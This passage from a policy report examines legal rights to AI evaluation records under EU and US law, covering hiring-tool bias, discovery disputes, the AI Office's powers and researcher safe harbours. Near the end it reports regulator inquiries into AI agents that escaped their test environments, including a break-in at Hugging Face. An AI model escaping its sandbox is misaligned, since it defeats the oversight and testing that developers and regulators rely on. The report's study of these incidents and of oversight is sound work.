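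This gives the vendor a stronger position than ordinary bargaining would. A model developer that refuses any agreement would break the law, and one that offers an agreement without the necessary information arguably would too. But Article 25 does not list evaluation results, and the two companies may disagree about what information is necessary. The vendor would struggle to sustain a long dispute with a supplier it cannot easily replace.

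Standard contract terms would help small vendors. The AI Office may recommend voluntary ones, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. They mention earlier sets of terms, including model clauses from 2023 for public bodies that buy AI, drafted with the Commission's support, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law.

The duty to make an agreement does not apply to free and open-source tools and components, but it does apply to open-source general-purpose models. This is awkward in practice because a vendor can download such a model without contacting its developer.

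### What a deployer receives under the Act

An employer that only uses a hiring tool has a much smaller entitlement. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use. These must state the accuracy the developer tested for and users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could change it. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

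The instructions must describe how the system performs for specific groups only "when appropriate", so the answer to the applicant's question depends on how that phrase is read. The same qualification applies to information about the test data. It is hard to see why group performance would be inappropriate to report for a tool that ranks job applicants, but a vendor that left it out could rely on the phrase to defend the omission.

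Even complete instructions are only a summary. Article 13 does not require a test report, sample sizes or logs, and it gives the employer no right to request them.

The employer has no right to documentation from the model's developer. Article 53 gives that right to companies that intend to integrate the model into an AI system, but the employer in the example has bought a finished system from someone else.

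This changes if the employer takes on the developer's role. Suppose its personnel department stops using the vendor's tool and sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the developer of the resulting system and takes on the developer's duties, including documentation and a conformity assessment. The company behind the chatbot must then cooperate by providing enough documentation to assess compliance, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing.

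The original developer can avoid this duty to cooperate with a single sentence clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company that wants to avoid such requests has an obvious reason to include that sentence in its terms. The personnel department would then have all the duties of a developer but no right under this paragraph to the records it needs to fulfil them.

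| Who can claim | From whom | What the AI Act provides | Are evaluation results named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities | The model's developer | Technical documentation, on request | Yes |
| Vendor that builds on the model | The model's developer | The Annex XII items and whatever else gives a good understanding of the model | No |
| Vendor of a high-risk system | Its suppliers, including the model's developer | The information, access and help set out in a written agreement | No, but the agreement can include them |
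| Company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one | The system's original developer | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the developer ruled out such use | No |
| Deployer | The developer of the high-risk system | Instructions for use | Only the accuracy level, the metrics and, when appropriate, group performance |
| Deployer | The model's developer | Nothing | No |

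### When these duties apply

The duties of general-purpose model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules for high-risk systems in listed fields, including hiring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the law from a larger package so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline.

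A vendor can therefore already claim documentation from the model's developer, but its customers cannot yet claim instructions from the vendor under Article 13. Some customers may wait longer because the amended Act keeps a grace period under Article 111(2), as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. High-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply generally come under them only after a significant change in design. This could give vendors of such systems a reason to postpone a redesign.

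### American proposals for a deployer's right

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was an early attempt to give deployers a right to evaluation records under state law. It required the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers documentation of how it had evaluated the system's performance and its measures against algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to disclose known limitations and provide what a deployer needed for its own impact assessment. The law exempted trade secrets from disclosure. Because the text referred to how the developer had evaluated the system, a developer could arguably have described a test for differences between men and women without disclosing the results. Colorado has since repealed the law, and its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

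The proposed AI Civil Rights Act would give deployers considerably more. Under section 102, developers and deployers would each have to consider whether harm is plausible before offering or using an algorithm for decisions about matters such as jobs or housing. If harm is plausible, they would have to hire an independent auditor.

The auditor's evaluation for the developer would cover much of what a full report needs. It would describe the metrics, the benchmarks, any testing across demographic groups, and the outputs the algorithm produced in testing. It would also state whether the test conditions were comparable to the expected conditions of use and identify other algorithms used to develop the product. The deployer's own evaluation would cover the specific use, including the data it planned to feed in and any extra tests it had run.

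Section 202 would require a developer, on a deployer's reasonable request, to provide the information the deployer needs to conduct its own evaluation and show its own compliance, including the report of the developer's evaluation. The bill lets companies redact trade secrets from public disclosures, but section 202 has no such exception for the report given to the deployer, and it sets no deadline for the developer to respond.

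For further checks, the developer could either cooperate with reasonable assessments by the deployer or the deployer's auditor, or commission an independent auditor itself and share the report on request. The audit it commissioned would examine its "policies and practices" and not necessarily the algorithm, so a developer with something to hide would have good reason to prefer that option.

A larger weakness is that the bill lets the developer make the preliminary judgement about whether harm is plausible, although the developer has the most to gain from deciding that it is not. It would be hard to reach that decision in good faith about a hiring tool, but a developer that does so records its reasons, sends them to the Federal Trade Commission and never has to hire an auditor. A deployer that requested the evaluation might then receive only the developer's explanation of why it had not looked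 further.

Unlike the AI Act, the bill might also give an employer a claim against the developer of the underlying model. It defines a developer as anyone who designs or substantially modifies an algorithm that is "intended or reasonably likely" to serve in such decisions, and section 202 does not limit requests to the deployer's direct supplier. The developer of a general-purpose model could argue that the model itself was not likely to be used this way, but this would be harder to argue once many hiring tools ran on it.

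### What developers can obtain from deployers

The vendor, in turn, needs the employer's evidence of how the tool performs on real applicants. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, states that systems should be monitored after sale so that developers can learn from their use and correct problems in time.

The developer of a high-risk system must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. This data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, but Article 72 does not oblige deployers to hand anything over. It also excludes the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities.

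Article 26 gives the developer a little more information. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the developer of what they find. They must also report serious incidents to the developer immediately. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination would qualify, but somebody at the employer has to notice it first. A recruiter who sees 30 names a day may not recognize a gradual decline in the ranking of foreign degrees as an incident.

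A vendor that wants regular data should therefore secure it in the contract, for example by requiring quarterly figures on shortlisting by group or permission to analyse the scores that already pass through its servers. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools apply. The original Act provided for a template in a binding implementing act by February 2026.

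Article 72 applies to the developer of the general-purpose model only if that company also provides a high-risk system. If the model causes the problem, its developer depends on the vendor to pass on the evidence, because Article 72 gives the developer no right to it.

In the United States, the AI Civil Rights Act would require a deployer to assess an algorithm's effects every year. If the deployer found harm, it would have to commission an independent audit and send the developer a summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. The developer would have to review these summaries every year and compare the algorithm's performance in use with its performance in testing.

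The developer would get a distorted picture, because a deployer that found no harm would send its finding to the Federal Trade Commission and not to the developer. Three summaries of harm would suggest a more widespread problem if the tool had four customers than if it had 400. The developer would know how many customers it had, but not how many of those that sent no summary had looked carefully for harm.

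Employers have reasons to resist a broader claim to their data. Details of who applied and who was rejected are personal, and a vendor might use them to improve products it sells to the employer's rivals. The bill would let the Commission decide to what extent developers could request additional information and for what purposes they could use it. It would also require contracts to prohibit either party from combining data received from the other with data from anyone else.

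That prohibition protects applicants and employers, but it could prevent the vendor from finding a problem. In the earlier calculation, one employer had too little data to distinguish a 10-point gap from chance, but ten employers' combined data was enough. If the prohibition covers even counts that cannot identify any applicant, the vendor would have to examine ten inconclusive results separately. An exception for aggregated figures used only to test for discrimination would solve most of this.

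### The hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose it is 2028, the delivery company and its vendor operate in the EU, and the grace period does not cover the tool. The company notices that applicants with foreign degrees have ranked lower since March. The tool's instructions for use give an overall accuracy figure and perhaps results by sex and age, but probably nothing about foreign degrees, since the vendor would have to think of that group before testing for it.

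The employer can report the shift to the vendor, and Article 26 may require it to. The employer cannot demand the vendor's test report unless its contract provides for that, and it has no claim on the model's developer.

The vendor has better options. If the model's developer has signed the Code of Practice, the vendor can ask what changed in March and expect a reply within 14 days. The developer might truthfully answer that it has never tested the model on CVs. The vendor would then have to rerun its own January test and compare the results. To find out whether the model is the cause, it would want to run the old version alongside the new one. The Act does not specifically guarantee access to an old version, but an agreement under Article 25 could, by requiring notice of updates and a period in which both versions remain available.

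Under the AI Civil Rights Act, the same employer could request the auditor's report on the tool and check whether the vendor had tested different groups under realistic conditions. The contract would have to specify how the vendor gives notice of material changes, and a material change would require a new evaluation before release. Whether the March update required one would depend on whether the bill covered the model's developer as a developer, or whether the vendor treated its supplier's update as a change to its own product.

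The employer's evidence would reach the vendor slowly. If the assessment covered a calendar year, the auditor might report the March shift the following February, and the summary could reach the vendor in March, a year after the rankings changed. Section 202 would not stop the employer from telling the vendor sooner.

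## What affected people and claimants in court can obtain

The employer has a contract with the vendor, but the rejected applicant has no contract with either company. She may want an explanation of her own rejection, which would tell her which parts of her CV, such as her foreign degree, lowered her score and whether a recruiter looked at the CV. European law gives her a fairly good claim to that explanation. She may also want the evaluation record, which would show how the tool treats applicants in general, but she usually has to sue to get it.

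### Explanations of a single decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in most of the Act's listed fields, including hiring. The right applies only if the decision affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

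The applicant would make this request to the employer, which can explain only what it understands. Punzi and colleagues connect the right to the documentation that developers pass down the supply chain, since an employer that gets little information from the vendor can give only a limited explanation. Article 86 also covers only systems in the Act's high-risk category, so a job applicant can hardly rely on it before the rules for hiring tools apply in December 2027.

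Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, she is already entitled to a copy of the personal data the employer holds about her, which should include her score and rank. For decisions that software makes without real human involvement, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be.

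The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

A recruiter's involvement might defeat the applicant's claim to this information. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. If the recruiters never look below the top 20 names, the applicant has a good argument that the ranking decided her application.

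Article 86 and the GDPR do not entitle her to the vendor's test report. If the vendor had used her own CV as a test case, she could probably claim only that entry and the tool's output for it. The explanation could still help her get the rest of the report, because she can show a court the statement that she would have ranked 12th instead of 60th with a domestic degree.

### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

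The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for harm from defective products and counts software as a product. Suppose one of the delivery company's robots runs into a pedestrian and breaks his wrist. He sues the robot's manufacturer, and Articles 9 and 10 work as follows:

1. He presents facts and evidence that make his claim plausible, perhaps a medical report and a video of the robot failing to slow down.
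2. If he asks for it, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. This could include its tests of how well the robot detects pedestrians.
3. The court weighs the interest in secrecy and can restrict who sees trade secrets, during the case and afterwards.
4. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut this.

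The pedestrian must still prove that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury, although the court presumes the causal link if the injury is typical of the defect. Even after full disclosure, technical complexity may make it excessively difficult for him to prove the defect, the causal link or both. The court must then presume what he cannot prove, provided he shows that it is likely.

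Under the recitals in the Council of the EU's text, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. The manufacturer might therefore have to extract the failed pedestrian tests from its logs and tabulate them, but it would not have to run a test it had never run. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, which matters if only a separate evaluator holds the raw record.

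These rules cover products first marketed or put into use after 8 December 2026. A substantial software update may bring an older product under them, because it counts as a new release. Member states must adopt national rules by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses that deadline, a claimant there normally cannot rely on the directive alone against a private party.

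None of this is likely to help the rejected applicant. The directive compensates for death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data, but she lost a job opportunity. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, though she would have to show that a product less safe than people can expect caused it, and an unfair ranking is hard to describe as a lack of safety.

### The directive that would have covered her

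The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. The proposal covered fault-based claims, and the Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of where it would help.

Article 3 of the proposal would have let a court order disclosure of evidence about a specific high-risk system suspected of causing damage. A person could have applied for an order before suing if the vendor or employer had refused her request for the evidence. She would have needed facts that made her claim plausible. The court could also have ordered the company to preserve the evidence. If the company disobeyed either order in a damages case, the court would have presumed that the company had breached the relevant duty of care, unless the company proved otherwise.

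In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. They may be enough for injured pedestrians, but for people whom an algorithm unfairly turns down, the withdrawal left disclosure to national procedure, which varies a great deal between member states.

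EU discrimination law gives the applicant some help. A German company twice turned down Galina Meister, an engineer with a Russian degree, without interviewing her. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a court could count the company's refusal to give any information among the facts that suggest discrimination. Once there are enough such facts, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate.

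### Discovery in the United States

US courts have much broader disclosure, called discovery. A claimant first has to file a complaint whose facts make the claim plausible. She can then demand documents relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs, unless privilege protects them. If the company objects, she can ask the judge to order it to produce them. The judge can also issue a protective order limiting who sees the documents. If the company defies an order to produce documents, the judge can treat disputed facts as proven or even decide the case against it.

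*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, resembles the invented hiring case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software without success. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) report in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that the court let his discrimination claims proceed in July 2024 because the speed and pattern of the rejections suggested automated screening. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

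Mobley needed no evaluation record to get that far, but he has had little success in obtaining one since. He asked for the group membership of people in the data Workday had used to evaluate bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the magistrate judge accepted this, according to the order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2025). Cen and colleagues read this as accepting that no evaluation data existed at all, which goes further than the order's wording. Workday had tested one of its tools for bias under its lawyers' guidance, and it claimed privilege over those tests.

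In May 2026 the magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, agreed. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that no regulator had received the data. She held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that the protection covers the testing code and results as well as the data, and that the district judge left the ruling in place in June. Both accounts come from firms that defend employers, and they are hard to reconcile with a summary on the news site PYMNTS, which describes Workday as producing the historical data behind its audits.

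Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. A party must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and under the contract the customers own their data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it, and the judge encouraged everyone to resolve the issue. She did order Workday to produce its own equal-employment filings, because it uses the same tools on its own applicants and the filings are relevant to what it knew.

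Workday did not cause all of the delay. In January 2026, months before these rulings, the district judge issued an order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2026) describing evidence "strongly suggesting" that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

### Thirteen disputes over evidence

Mobley's case is one of 13 cases or groups of cases that Cen and colleagues examined. They found the cases through their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports, citations and AI-assisted legal search. The resulting sample is reasonable for studying how companies resist disclosure but poor for estimating how often they succeed. Six of the cases show how much the results varied.

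| Case | System | What claimants obtained or a court granted | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | Ratings of teachers from pupils' test scores | Part of the source code, for their expert only | The other teachers' and pupils' data needed to recompute a score |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | Idaho's budgets for disability care | Training data, weights, inputs and outputs | Accuracy and bias tests, because the state had never run any |
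| MiDAS | Michigan's detection of unemployment fraud | Claim files and a list of about 44,000 people | Emails from mailboxes that no longer existed |
| *CoreLogic* | Screening of tenants for criminal records | Settings, training materials and overall flagging rates | Results by race for all applicants, which the company had not recorded |
| *Huskey v. State Farm* | Sorting of insurance claims | About 14,700 pages identifying nearly two dozen tools | In the first phase, any claims data or an answer about bias tests |
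| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | Predictions used in decisions about care | Documents on the tool's design and purpose | Source code, data, rules and medical guidelines |

The researchers identify seven things that companies have and claimants usually lack: the model, data, documentation, logs from use, expertise, computing power and the technical infrastructure to run tests. An evaluation report gives claimants only part of what they lack. The Houston teachers' expert had some of the code but could not reproduce any of the scores.

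Companies may resist by arguing that the evidence is unnecessary because a general description of the system is enough, the developer's own studies already show it works, or a human made the decision. They may also object that the evidence is secret, contains other people's data, or would cost too much to produce. In the Michigan litigation, the state agency proposed to print its records screen by screen and scan them to PDF, while the other side argued that a single database query would do.

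The clearest figures on court-ordered disclosure concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21. New Jersey's appeals court was an exception. It noted that the developer or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that all the studies the state cited were older than the version used in the case. Someone who obtains a company's evaluation should check who conducted it and whether it predates the version in question before relying on it.

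### A proposed test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for such disputes. In the first step, the judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

The second step starts from the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. For a biased hiring tool, the researchers suggest permission to send it queries, information on how the employer uses it, and possibly a sample of applications. The judge then compares the benefit $B$ of the access requested with the risk $R$ to the company, and does the same for the minimum:

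$$\frac{B_{\text{requested}}}{R_{\text{requested}}} \geq \frac{B_{\text{minimum}}}{R_{\text{minimum}}}$$

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own. The risk is the vendor's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the minimum access would cost the claimant $100,000 to replicate and exposes the vendor to an expected loss of $10,000, a ratio of 10. The report on the vendor's bias tests might save her $40,000 at a risk of $2,000. Its ratio is 20, which is above 10, so she gets it. The complete raw record might save her $300,000 but carry a 5% chance of leaking a secret worth $2 million, an expected loss of $100,000. Its ratio is 3, which is below 10, so that request fails.

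In the third step, the company can offer a substitute that serves the same purpose with an equal or better ratio, such as supervised testing in place of source code. If the company values secrecy more than the case, it can instead let the court draw an adverse inference, meaning the court may assume the evidence would have hurt the company's case.

The third step is the most useful part, because it lets the company protect what it cares about most without defeating the claim. The ratio is weaker because it measures how expensive the access would be to replicate, not how much it would prove, so a costly but uninformative dataset scores well. The researchers reply that nobody can know in advance what evidence will prove. The risk figure also has to come mostly from the company, which can exaggerate it. In the first step, a judge has to guess what the claimant could prove with records that neither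 of them has seen.

### Does a claimant need the record to get the record?

The researchers call the central problem a "Catch-22" because the claimant needs evidence to justify her request, but the company has it. They describe the result as the "privatization of proof".

Their cases show ways around this. Mobley had the times of his rejections. The plaintiffs in *Huskey* had a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black customers were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. The defence in New Jersey pointed to a similar DNA program, FST, whose code a federal court had ordered released. An audit of that code found that the program dropped some genetic data from its calculations, a step not described in the published method.

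All of them had evidence of a pattern, or evidence from another source. The applicant has only one rejection letter, so the objection is nearly correct in her case. A right to an explanation would help because it could give her the first fact. A union or campaign group that collects many people's rejections would also help.

Courts can also order evidence released in stages. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an older employment case, the judge had a sample of backup tapes restored to check for useful evidence before deciding on the rest, and then split the cost. For an AI tool, the vendor could first list the tests it has run, then provide the relevant report, and open the raw record only if the report raises doubts. Staging can also lead a defendant to seek a ruling before the later evidence is released. State Farm won a first phase limited to identifying its tools, then argued that the court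 should decide class status on that thin record. The judge refused and ordered the second phase.

### Speculative requests and candid testing

Companies worry that claimants with weak cases will demand everything, hoping to find something or force a settlement. Such demands can be a real burden. OpenAI objected that newspapers suing it over copyright had asked it to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements. In the Michigan cases, a state department estimated that compliance could cost over $1 million, but the court still ordered production. Such estimates come from the party that wants to avoid the work, and they concern databases and emails. A request for the latest bias test of one named product takes little work to answer, so the burden is a better reason to narrow a request than to refuse it.

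The argument that disclosure discourages honest testing is more serious, because a vendor that looks for discrimination and finds it has created evidence against itself. The Idaho case offers some support, since lawyers advised the state to stop any testing or improvement of its budget tool during the litigation. After the Workday ruling, both Maatman and colleagues and Houston Harbaugh advised companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays privileged. This evidence shows how companies respond to the risk, but not how many tests they have cancelled.

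A company that can safely say it has no results has little reason to produce any, so secrecy does not solve the problem. Cen and colleagues make this point about Workday's answer in 2025. A duty to test would remove the company's choice about whether to test. It would also weaken a claim of privilege over the required test, because Judge Beeler relied partly on the fact that Workday's tests were for legal advice and had not gone to a regulator. Extra tests could still stay private, which may be acceptable if the required test covers the main groups and the claimant can see it.

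### The applicant's case

In the EU, the applicant should start with the employer. Under the GDPR she can ask for her score, her rank and an explanation of how the tool used her degree. If the answer suggests that foreign degrees count against applicants, she can argue that this disadvantages people of her ethnic origin, and ask for the vendor's tests of that effect. If the employer refuses to tell her anything, she can cite the Meister ruling. Whether she can compel the vendor to produce its report depends on national law.

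In the United States she could demand far more, but only after filing a plausible complaint, and a single rejection might not be enough to make it plausible. She could then request the tool's tests from the vendor and other applicants' results from the employer. She should sue both, or subpoena whichever is not a defendant, since Mobley had difficulty because the vendor and its customers each pointed to the other. She would also need to subpoena the evaluator of the underlying model, whose report probably would not cover CVs.

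If the vendor truthfully answers that it never tested for foreign degrees, she needs permission to run matched CVs through the version of the tool that scored her, which the researchers describe as minimum access, and an expert to do it. If the vendor has replaced that version and kept no copy, the court can penalise the loss only if the vendor had a duty to preserve it.

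## What regulators, researchers and the public can obtain

Regulators can ask for evaluation records without being in a dispute, unlike a rejected applicant, who needs one before she can demand them. Researchers have few rights to these records and little protection when they run their own tests, and the public mostly gets summaries.

### The EU's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation that developers must prepare and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. That could include prompts and logs, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

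If the documents are not enough, the Office can test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work on its behalf. Article 92 does not give university teams the right to examine a model for their own research.

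For such an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can demand any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the Commission's work, because the developer could otherwise learn the test questions and train the model on them. With logging off, only the Commission has a complete record of its tests.

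Outsiders are unlikely to see the Commission's file on a developer. The regulation gives access to the developer under investigation, and only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can then normally read the file without redactions, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a vendor that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office about the developer. The complaint may prompt the Office to request the records that the vendor could not get, but the vendor has no right to read them.

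A national authority will usually supervise the hiring tool itself. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 74 of the AI Act will give that authority access to the vendor's documentation and test data and, in narrower circumstances, to the tool's source code. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation they need for their work. The applicant could complain to one of these bodies, which could then read the test report that the vendor refused to give her, although confidentiality rules would limit what it could pass on.

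### Model reports under the Code of Practice

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice commit to giving the AI Office a model report, without being asked, when they release a model with systemic risk. They can send it up to 15 business days later if they send an interim report first. The model report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

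The AI Office therefore gets a full report and a small part of the raw record. Five samples will usually expose a widespread fault, such as the one that affected half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline, but can easily miss a less common one. If a grader marked 10% of the answers wrongly, the chance that five random samples include at least one such answer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 30 samples, it would be 96%. The Code lets the Office ask for more samples, which would be wise whenever a decision depends on a particular score.

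The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information from it.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by the 26th. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how they monitor use after release, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

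The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and accounts differ on what happens to a company that ignores one. Mondaq describes fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Euractiv says a company that doesn't respond can be fined only after a second request. Article 91 obliges the developer to supply the information either way.

The companies answered the Commission's questions. In November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. She said the companies had been reporting incidents but sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the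 Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

Any power to request documents has a weakness, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in and found three incidents of its own. If a regulator had asked for a list of incidents a month earlier, Anthropic could have honestly sent an empty one, because nobody had yet read the raw records that showed them.

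It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that some experts therefore think the Act does not apply, while a Commission official thinks it can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If these experts are right, the Commission's claim to records is weakest for unreleased models, where a regulator would most want early warning.

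### What three American states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a transparency report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, gives the results, and states how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

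California's authorities automatically receive only slightly more than the public. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from the Public Records Act and gives nobody an automatic right to the full assessment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the tests, and to keep those records for five years after withdrawing the model. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of this text with language close to California's. Large developers will publish a framework and a report with each new model, and will send summaries of their internal-use assessments to a new office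 in the Department of Financial Services. The earlier version would have been more useful to an investigator because it required developers to create and keep detailed test records.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an annual audit of catastrophic risk from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of them. Kalkar and colleagues compare the law with seven other American laws and bills on who must be audited, by whom and how often, but not on who receives the report. That matters as much as the other details, because a regulator that receives the whole report can ask why the auditor accepted a weak test, while one that receives only a certificate has to trust the auditor.

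Publication at least lets outsiders compare companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. A framework is a company's policy for testing for and handling severe risks, so readers can use it to work out which evaluation records should exist. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies promise rather than what they do. But the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so companies can dispute specific entries.

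They also found many promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and some weakened their commitments without explaining why. SB 53 gives large developers a reason to keep the wording vague, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when they break their own frameworks.

### Receiving a record or running a test

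A researcher who suspects that the hiring tool underrates foreign degrees could ask for the vendor's logs of last year's real applications or for permission to test the tool with matched CVs, but a right to one does not include a right to the other.

NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) says that inputs and outputs may be enough to study discrimination, but that other questions require access to the model's components or the company's design decisions. It identifies three risks: researchers may face legal claims, companies may lose trade secrets or weaken their safeguards, and people whose data is in the records may lose their privacy. A loan applicant whose file helps to prove discrimination may want that result but still want to limit who reads the file.

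### Safe harbours for independent testers

Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot, but account holders must accept terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Their terms prohibited much safety research, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards, and companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

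The paper behind the brief, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposes two such promises to researchers who follow a company's rules for disclosing flaws: a legal promise not to sue them, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing itself. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws.

Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can also claim to be a researcher, and a company that sees only the questions has to decide within minutes whether to block the account. Vetting researchers in advance would solve part of this problem, but a company that did its own vetting could favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. The paper therefore suggests that universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. Testers without an institution would still need a quick way to appeal against a suspension.

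The review describes policies from 2023 and 2024, and companies may have improved them since. Even an ideal safe harbour would not have helped researchers study the July break-in at Hugging Face, because no outside account had access to OpenAI's test set-up. Researchers could learn about it only from records.

### The Digital Services Act as a model

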